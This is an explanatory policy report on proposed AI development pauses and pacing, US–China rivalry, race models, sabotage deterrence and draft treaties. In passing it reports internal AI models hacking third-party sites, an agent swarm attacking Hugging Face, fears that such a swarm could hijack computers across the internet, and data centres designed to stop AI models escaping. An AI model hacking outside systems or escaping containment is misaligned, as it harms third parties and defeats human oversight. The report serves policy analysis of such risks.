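# Keeping AI Development Pauses from Escalating State Rivalry, and Sustaining AI Research Across Borders

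## What would an AI pause be, and who would have to take part?

An AI pause is a halt to a defined kind of advanced AI development, for either a fixed or an open-ended period. Pacing is a milder measure in which developers advance AI capability more slowly than they technically could, without stopping. Both ideas drew serious political attention in 2026, and both face the same difficulty between states. A halt could ease the competition between the United States and China, which each fear falling behind, but it could also intensify that competition if one government believes the other will use the time to pull ahead.

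Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers make such a system in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) over weeks or months to improve its outputs. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used for this, and engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, published in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 trillion trillion operations. Compute comes up in nearly every pause proposal because it is physical, and a government can count chips and find large buildings far more easily than it can observe a new idea.

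Advocates of a pause generally want to stop some of the research that aims to make AI systems more capable (capabilities research) but allow research that aims to make them less likely to cause harm (safety research). However, both kinds of research use the same chips and often involve the same people.

### Four things called a pause

People use the word for arrangements that differ in who stops and, more importantly for rivalry, in who remains free to carry on.

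A company pause binds one developer, and several took place in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties' sites. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recounts that both companies then paused training on new models and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. The pauses were only partial: OpenAI suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, training in higher-risk environments. In late September, after more trouble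 with its agents, OpenAI went further and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only once the company was confident in additional safeguards. Each company set its own terms, and none of the pauses required anything of competitors.

A national pause binds every developer in one country. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for one in late November 2026, urging Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The US government has already shown that it can hold up American models. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according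 to Fortune (2026). Those measures restricted access to finished models but left the companies free to train new ones. The Center for American Progress adds that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt from the US release framework. A national pause on development would have a more serious version of the same gap, because Chinese laboratories could continue working while American law stopped their US competitors.

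In an allied slowdown, companies in the leading country and its allies try to avoid this problem by agreeing to slow down only as much as their lead allows. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection of model weights against theft, partly to give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. The September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes industry coordination on pace among its steps. An allied slowdown doesn't require an agreement with China, but the lead must be real and someone must know roughly how long it is.

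In a joint pause, rival states stop AI development together, and each has some way to check that the other has stopped. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke (2026) considers a version in which the NATO states and China sign an agreement capping the compute a developer may use to train a model. He points out that such a cap would not pause AI development, even if set below the amounts developers commonly use, because models trained within the cap would keep improving through better training data and algorithms.

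Epoch AI's figures support his point. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a fifth of what GPT-4 had needed, yet scored 145 on Epoch's capabilities index against GPT-4's 126. Both compute figures are estimates, but it is hard to dispute that a cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have permitted a much stronger model less than three years later. An agreement that limits only compute is therefore better described as pacing than as a pause.

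### What the companies' employees asked for

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day it had 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Of these, 267 had signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By early August the software developer Simon Willison was reporting 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, his Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

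The signatories worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and so help build their own successors. They argued that if this work speeds up sharply, AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Fortune quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

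The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the letter called for coordination because no single company or country can slow things down alone, and that it did not ask anyone to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each party would prefer that everyone hold back, but each does worse by holding back alone, so nobody does. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic's support for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and notes that neither company formally paused while it waited for one.

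Governments have some reason to take the letter seriously, because its signatories know the systems better than almost anyone outside the companies and many of them would lose money from a slowdown. But the letter offers little evidence for its claims. IFP examined them and found empirical support for the claim that AI is taking over more and more AI research, but much less certainty about what follows from it. Anthropic's measurements suggested that capabilities began improving faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

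IFP also found "pacing" too vague to act on and proposed a conditional meaning. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to move chips and staff from that research to safety work, protecting society against AI-enabled harms, or wider use of existing AI. Capabilities might still advance much faster under this scheme than today. A company or official who "supports pacing" may therefore mean this scheme or something closer to a halt.

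### Who could break a pause

Any developer able to train a frontier model could break a pause, and for now those developers are concentrated in the United States and China. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, which Epoch AI lists as both American and British. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

The usual estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results from many separate tests into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking reached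 145 in November 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o3 reached 147 in April.

The seven-month average is uncertain. Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking has an uncertainty range of about four points, which is nearly three months of progress at the pace between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index also excludes models that companies run internally and outsiders can't test. Its data end in December 2025, and in July 2026 Moonshot reopened the argument by announcing Kimi K3, a far larger open-weight model. The blogger scaling01 (2026) reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. A developer's selection of tests is weak evidence, but seven months is a historical average and does not measure the gap in November 2026.

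The size of the gap matters most for an allied slowdown. If the leaders are *g* months ahead and drop to a fraction *r* of their former speed while the followers keep theirs, the lead runs out after *g*/(1 − *r*) months. A seven-month lead would last seven months under a complete stop and 14 months at half speed. A four-month lead would last four and eight months. This assumes that followers would keep their speed without a leader to learn from, which may be wrong. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reports that on 8 September 2026 US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models. If such copying explains part of China's progress, slower American progress would slow Chinese developers too.

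Few other countries come close to these two. France has Mistral, whose Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, below the 139 DeepSeek's R1 had reached that January. India is among the largest users of AI, but The Daily Jagran (2026) describes its access to powerful models as a continuing difficulty, and its government prefers flexible governance to strict international rules. Finke's choice of NATO and China as signatories reflects this concentration, since together they include nearly every state with a frontier developer. He assumes that the states left out have much less capability, though not a negligible amount. A pause could therefore begin with two governments. The longer it lasted, the more other countries would matter, particularly if they could start from open-weight models that Chinese companies had already published.

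### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government has offered to slow down. Their reasons differ, and so does what it might take to change their minds.

The most quoted American statement came from Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was due to lead the US side in AI talks with China. At a Breitbart News event on 8 September 2026, he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He also said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI. Taken literally, the first remark gives China's refusal as the reason not to pause, which leaves room for a pause that China joined and the United States could check. This is the Center for American Progress's optimistic interpretation. Its pessimistic interpretation is that Chinese cooperation would not change the US position.

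President Trump's position gives the pessimists more support. At the White House summit on 24 September, he and President Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November he told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". SI, for superintelligence, is his administration's term for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but acknowledged that its "bad elements" needed careful management, according to A News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). This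 objection to regulation does not depend on what China does, so a Chinese promise to stop would not answer it.

Xi has spoken much more warmly about cooperation. In July he told an AI conference in Shanghai that development should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and that AI must always remain under human control. In a post around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and mere technological competition, and demanded that the United States first apply any rules to its own companies. Many observers took the post as a signal of China's conditions for talks. After the Shenzhen meeting, Beijing used its official account to call for greater coordination on AI safety risks, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports.

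Coordinating on risk is much less than agreeing to a pause, though. According to the account in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), Xi urged wider adoption of AI at the same APEC gathering and called it one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth". His public statements therefore don't establish that China would refuse a pause, as Bessent is certain it would, or that China is willing to accept one.

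The two governments have agreed on three modest steps: the alert system, a Super Intelligence Dialogue in which they expect to compare methods of testing models, and an understanding that people must stay involved in military decisions. VOA notes that the last of these did not appear in any written statement. The two countries also continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration announced new restrictions to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day.

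### Why research links are part of the problem

Even if both governments wanted a joint pause tomorrow, they would lack much of the technical means to run one. Someone would have to define which training runs or experiments are dangerous enough to stop. Verification, which means checking compliance without trusting the other side, needs equipment and methods that engineers are still developing. IFP wants a US consortium to build prototypes and Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. Later, someone would have to judge whether it is safe to resume. One option Finke considers is a council of AI safety experts whose approval would loosen the limits.

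AI scientists are qualified to do this work, but many of them work for competing laboratories and universities. The Center for American Progress therefore proposes a working group of scientists, companies and officials from the United States and China, and asks both governments to commit to publishing research on how to keep AI systems under control. Chinese officials will have little confidence in a test designed only by Americans unless Chinese specialists can examine it and find its faults, and the same is true of American officials and Chinese tests. If restrictions cut off ordinary scientific contact between the two countries, each government would have to rely on experts who had never worked with their counterparts when negotiating a pause.

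## Why might a pause make rivalry worse?

A pause can worsen rivalry by giving one government a new reason to fear the other. Even two governments acting in good faith may abandon a pause if each thinks waiting is more dangerous than resuming development.

### How a halt can lead back to a race

Bessent feared that the rival would catch up while the leader waited. As the gap narrows, critics in the leading country accuse the government of giving away its advantage. Eventually it restarts development in a hurry, with less patience for safety work than before. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a leading and a following AI programme and found that a cap on monthly risk could make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe while raising the overall risk to the world. The cap slowed the leader late in development, so the follower could catch up when both had very powerful systems.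 His inputs are assumptions for an imagined scenario and don't estimate real risks.

Several analysts think the fear of being overtaken is exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They copy American models' outputs and reuse methods that American companies have proven, and without this help they would be about twice as far behind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American restraint would slow China for this reason, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points to a US advantage of about nine to one in AI compute. If they are right, Washington has less to fear from slowing down than Bessent suggests. But the same argument gives Beijing a reason to dislike an American slowdown, since China would remain behind and lose some of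 the progress it gets from American work.

If the United States and China both pause, each still has to wonder what the other is doing in private. Developers run new models internally before outsiders see them, and a small team can improve an algorithm without a new building. Suppose Chinese intelligence can't rule out a hidden American project. If China stays idle and the project is real, it could fall far behind. If it starts a small project of its own and the suspicion was wrong, it has broken the agreement but protected itself. Wrongly breaking the agreement looks less dangerous than wrongly trusting the United States, so China starts the project. American intelligence then picks up signs of a real violation, even though the suspicion that caused it was false.

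A pause on training would also probably leave chip factories running, because businesses would still want to use existing models and safety researchers would need compute. When the pause ends, or one party quits, the chips bought for those purposes can go into training. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which would give each side 16 times its original stock after two years. A country that broke the pause then could reach the frozen frontier much faster than if it had done so on the first day, and its rival would have less time to react. Each government can foresee this, so the other's growing stock gives it a reason to build up its own.

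The trailing country may also see a call for restraint as an attempt at containment, because stopping everyone where they stand preserves the leader's advantage. If the leader also restricts the trailing country's access to chips, officials there may conclude that safety is a pretext. They then refuse the pause and spend more on domestic chips and laboratories. The leader takes this refusal as proof that its rival intended to race all along.

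At worst, rivalry during a pause could lead to sabotage or war. A government that expects to lose permanently has a motive to act while it still can. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI work if it believed US companies were nearing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). He concludes that a large US lead could look to China like "a closing window". The warning concerns a race, but a pause would create the same pressure if the trailing country thought the leader was cheating, or if the lead kept widening during the pause. If both sides kept the pause and each believed the other was keeping it, that pressure would disappear.

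### The security dilemma

Much of this follows from what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress is clearly defensive, for example, but a tank brigade might be there to defend a border or to cross it.

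Most preparations for an AI pause could serve either peaceful or hostile purposes. Inspectors need to know where a rival's data centres are, how much electricity they use and how they are protected, but the same information would serve as a list of targets. Monitoring equipment attached to chips could detect forbidden training runs, but its hosts may reasonably suspect that it could also be used to steal secrets. A reserve of chips could be meant for customers or for restarting AI development.

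Even a safety team can look threatening to a rival. Its researchers learn how to make models follow instructions reliably, which also makes the models more useful to an army. Its cybersecurity staff have to test how well a model can break into networks. And a government that moves its best engineers into safety work for two years keeps together the staff it would need to resume capabilities research quickly.

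*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum before Amodei's September proposals, argued that he had ignored the security dilemma and that by stressing hostility towards China he was helping to create the danger he wanted to avoid. This criticism is strongest if both governments mainly want to be safe. If one wants to dominate, it can exploit reassurance, and the more cautious state is right to arm. American strategists had the same argument about the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Amodei and his critics disagree about China's intentions, which neither can observe directly, so they draw opposite conclusions from the same chip controls.

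### What race models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models the temptation to cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI first. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

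Suppose two teams both know that one leads by an amount *d*, and let *e* be the enmity between them, with 1 meaning complete enmity. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful, the follower can drop its own precautions and overtake. The leader can maintain a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the follower. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead supports a safety level of 0.5. If the teams are level, neither takes any precautions.

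"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that information makes the race more dangerous. In one example, two completely hostile teams each have a capability between 0 and 2. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, the best strategy for both is full safety, because cutting a corner certainly raises the risk of disaster but only slightly improves the odds of winning. If both capabilities are public, the average chance of disaster rises to about 42%, mostly because the teams sometimes discover that they are close. Adding teams can also raise the danger, particularly when risk-taking matters more than skill.

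In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager model a race in which better performance improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage is more decisive. Knowing more about a rival tends to lower the risk when the gap is wide, because the follower has little reason to take safety risks for a slim chance of victory and the leader has room to be careful. But it tends to raise the risk when the gap is narrow, because each state learns that a small shortcut might decide the contest.

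By this logic, an announcement like Moonshot's in July, suggesting that a Chinese model had nearly caught up, could make both countries less careful. The result shouldn't count against inspections in general, because both models concern knowledge of a rival's *capability*, and neither includes an agreement that anyone could break. Knowing about a rival's *conduct* has a different effect, since a government that can see that no forbidden training run is under way has less reason to start one. In Gan's model, which does include an agreement, monitoring deters secret advances, although mutual racing remains a stable outcome. The ideal inspection would confirm that the rival had stopped without revealing how good its best unreleased model was, but that is hard to arrange. Gan cites an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance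 can threaten a state's security, though his own model leaves out this risk.

### The dispute over Amodei's essay

The best recent example of a rival taking a slowdown proposal as a threat began on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities. He shared the employees' worry about automated AI research, and he thought the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what misaligned systems might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

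Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

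Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, explains that Amodei would limit an allied slowdown to what the American lead over China allowed. If China pulled ahead, Amodei believed, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks American companies were trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided an accident, he wrote, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and prevent the theft of model weights. He expected these measures to widen the US lead over three to five years. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting a lead "as large as possible".

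His reasoning is consistent with an earlier ChinaTalk interview, in which he said that if the two countries were neck and neck, nothing would stop either from pushing on, since each step would bring economic and military value. A wide lead gives the country in front time to be careful, as it does in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. He did not rule out agreements with China. Kumari lists several that he considered, including bans on particular dangerous uses, shared testing, a global standards body and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He thought a broad limit on AI progress would be much harder to agree on, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous. Any deal would need either strong verification or terms so modest that breaking them would not give a country an overwhelming military advantage.

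Beijing objected that this was containment justified on safety grounds. On Sunday the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On Monday the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports more detailed objections from three researchers whom the *Global Times* interviewed. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that a company that says its product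 decides national security stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

The objection has some merit because, under Amodei's plan, American companies would slow down only as much as their lead allowed, while chip controls would hold China back whether or not it agreed to anything. China would then have to negotiate limits from a weaker position. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to frontier compute. Beijing's answers are incomplete too. Guo called for everyone to work together but did not say what China would stop doing if the chip controls were lifted, which Amodei would need to know. Lee also observed that both countries want to avoid depending on a technology the other can cut off, and China can apply pressure of its own by restricting the rare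 earths that American industry needs.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a two-team race, safety depends on the size of the lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Chip controls may increase the lead, but if China takes them as hostile they also increase the enmity, so the leader could end up either more or less able to be cautious. Amodei stresses the effect on the lead, while Beijing stresses the effect on enmity. Their disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

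The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying on Sunday, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and on Monday calling efforts to slow development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. Yet he was more willing than Amodei to sell chips to China. NDTV notes that he had been open to exports of Nvidia's H200, which Beijing avoided to develop its own industry.

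People on both sides also mistook private opinions for government policy. Stan remarks that China's Commerce Ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it came from the White House. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credited the "Cold War playbook" phrase to Xi, although it came from the newspaper's editorial. The two presidents still agreed on their incident-alert system 10 days later. The episode is therefore evidence that a pacing proposal can provoke suspicion, but not that it makes cooperation impossible.

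### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of force could restrain an AI race without requiring rivals to trust each other. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known version of this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since every major power can expect this, none would have much to gain by trying.

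A rival would start with espionage and could then covertly interfere with training runs. If that failed, it might openly launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems and, as a last resort, strike the data centres with missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that such threats already shape relations between the major powers. It recommends that governments make this deterrence more stable by explaining their escalation steps in advance, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

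Critics doubt that sabotage deters as reliably as nuclear weapons do. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state watching chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms, or mistake harmless activity for a threat. It might then attack too late, or attack a harmless project. There is no obvious equivalent of a missile launch, so each government would have to decide for itself when to act. Sabotage may only delay a project, which gives the victim a reason to hide and harden its facilities, and gives its rival a reason to strike before that happens. A missile attack on another nuclear power's territory could start the war that the policy was meant to prevent. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the claim that a trailing country could disable the leader's AI without a full-scale war is "hotly contested".

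In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work with imperfect information, and that fear of a mistaken attack gives states a reason to agree on clearer limits and better verification. They also argued that states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone gave it a name. The original paper had already addressed part of the worry about escalation, arguing that governments would have many options short of missiles and could warn each other what would trigger their use.

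These replies are reasonable in calm conditions but weaker for a pause that is already in trouble, when suspicion is high and a growing chip reserve leaves less time to investigate. The threat could make a violation less attractive if inspections were already in place. But a government that was threatened before inspections began would have good reason to refuse them, because the inspectors' maps would help its rival aim an attack.

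### The danger of racing on

The alternative to a risky pause is continued competition, which can also escalate, even if neither country breaks a promise. Each speeds up when it sees the other's progress, and if they are close, both have reasons to shorten safety tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports Anthropic's warning that a neck-and-neck race would erode safety standards. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that unchecked escalation by either side could endanger the world, even though each has rational economic and security aims.

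Most of the dangers of a pause are also present in a race. In both cases, chips accumulate, companies keep their best models private, and a government that is losing may consider force. A pause also creates a promise that each side can accuse the other of breaking, and it leaves chips available for a sudden restart. In a race, systems keep becoming more capable, which makes it more dangerous to lose to a rival or to lose control of the technology. The Institute for Law & AI commentary concludes that the United States and China would probably both be better off calling off the race and obtaining transformative AI simultaneously through a jointly run laboratory. It acknowledges that coordination would remain difficult even if both governments came to see the race as foolish.

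## What would the proposed agreements require, and how would they end?

Four proposals published between November 2025 and August 2026 differ widely in what they would require of governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a full draft treaty that could halt frontier AI development for decades. "AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a scenario in which the United States and China slow down together and later pause. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes that each country make AI safer at home without a treaty. The IFP recommendations of August 2026 would prepare the US government for a slowdown without committing it to one.

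| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | Sheehan | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The United States and China; others join with little say | Nobody | Nobody |
| What it limits | Large training runs, chip clusters, and research on better AI methods and chips | Where chips go and how capable new models may be | Whatever each government chooses to limit at home | Nothing yet |
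| What stays allowed | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI | Commercial AI below a shared ceiling | AI development in both countries | AI development and wider use of existing AI |
| Who enforces it | Both governments and a joint technical body; any member by force as a last resort | Auditors from both countries | Each country's own authorities | US agencies, if they later decide to act |
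| If it breaks down | A country that leaves gives up its large chip clusters or risks attack | The race resumes | There is no treaty to break | The United States keeps the tools it has built |

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their proposed agreement would limit the size of training runs instead.

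Countries would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show officials its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover further training of models that existed before the treaty, because anyone can already download many of them and no government could recall them. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about three times the proposed maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP, and training GPT-4 took about 21 times the maximum.

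The treaty would also cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared, monitored facilities. The threshold follows from the training limits. Running efficiently, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could train a minor model but would struggle to train a banned one. Owners could keep their chips and go on selling services based on existing models.

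The restrictions on research are the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute would lose its effect without it. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of AI capability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years after the treaty began, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would achieve what had taken about 243 times as much compute at the start. Countries would therefore ban or supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Researchers could not publish or teach anything in the banned category. They could still work on applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, and officials could grant exceptions to the training limits for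 safety evaluations.

An executive council would run the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body would handle the daily work, and its director could change a limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues want nearly every other country to join. They estimate that a US pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

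However, the veto would let the United States or China block a surprise inspection on its own territory, since these inspections would need the council's unanimous approval. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on what the draft calls protective actions. These would normally follow sanctions and diplomacy, and could include cyberattacks, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Scher and colleagues argue that writing these actions into the treaty makes the threat clearer and allows the treaty to restrict it, for example by ruling out territorial conquest. Members would also agree in advance not to retaliate against a justified action, but it is hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep that promise after a rival bombed it. The draft therefore has many of the same problems as deterrence by sabotage.

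A country could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, though a government that had decided to race to develop AI would have strong reason to refuse. The country could still face protective actions after it left.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all of this at once, so they describe one possible series of steps. American and Chinese leaders would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on dangerous systems and warn each other before large training runs. After that they would test ways to check compliance, negotiate the limits and put the treaty into force. The alert system and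 dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 resemble the earliest steps.

They concede that the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also concede that inspections could expose secrets and that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They accept these losses and risks because they think a race to superintelligence is more likely to end in extinction.

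Scher and colleagues also claim that the treaty would be "technically sufficient" if countries adopted it today, and they repeated this when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. By then the claim was getting weaker. The draft controls training but mostly leaves people free to run existing models, which in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. They warned that once such models existed, governments would also have to control how people used them. A year later IFP reported that Anthropic's models had improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. One experiment by a developer on its own models proves little, but it suggests that a treaty signed now would need more intrusive rules than the draft contains.

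### Plan A

Kokotajlo's group calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, alarming AI advances in the late 2020s convince the US president to offer China a deal. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down nearly all the existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect.

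Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek then continue to train stronger models in these data centres in the early 2030s, under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise at the same time and rate. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when the models are about as good as the most gifted people. During the pause, huge numbers of these models work on how to make more advanced AI safe, inside data centres designed to stop them escaping. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AI systems share their aims, they give those systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, and restart development towards superintelligence. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project.

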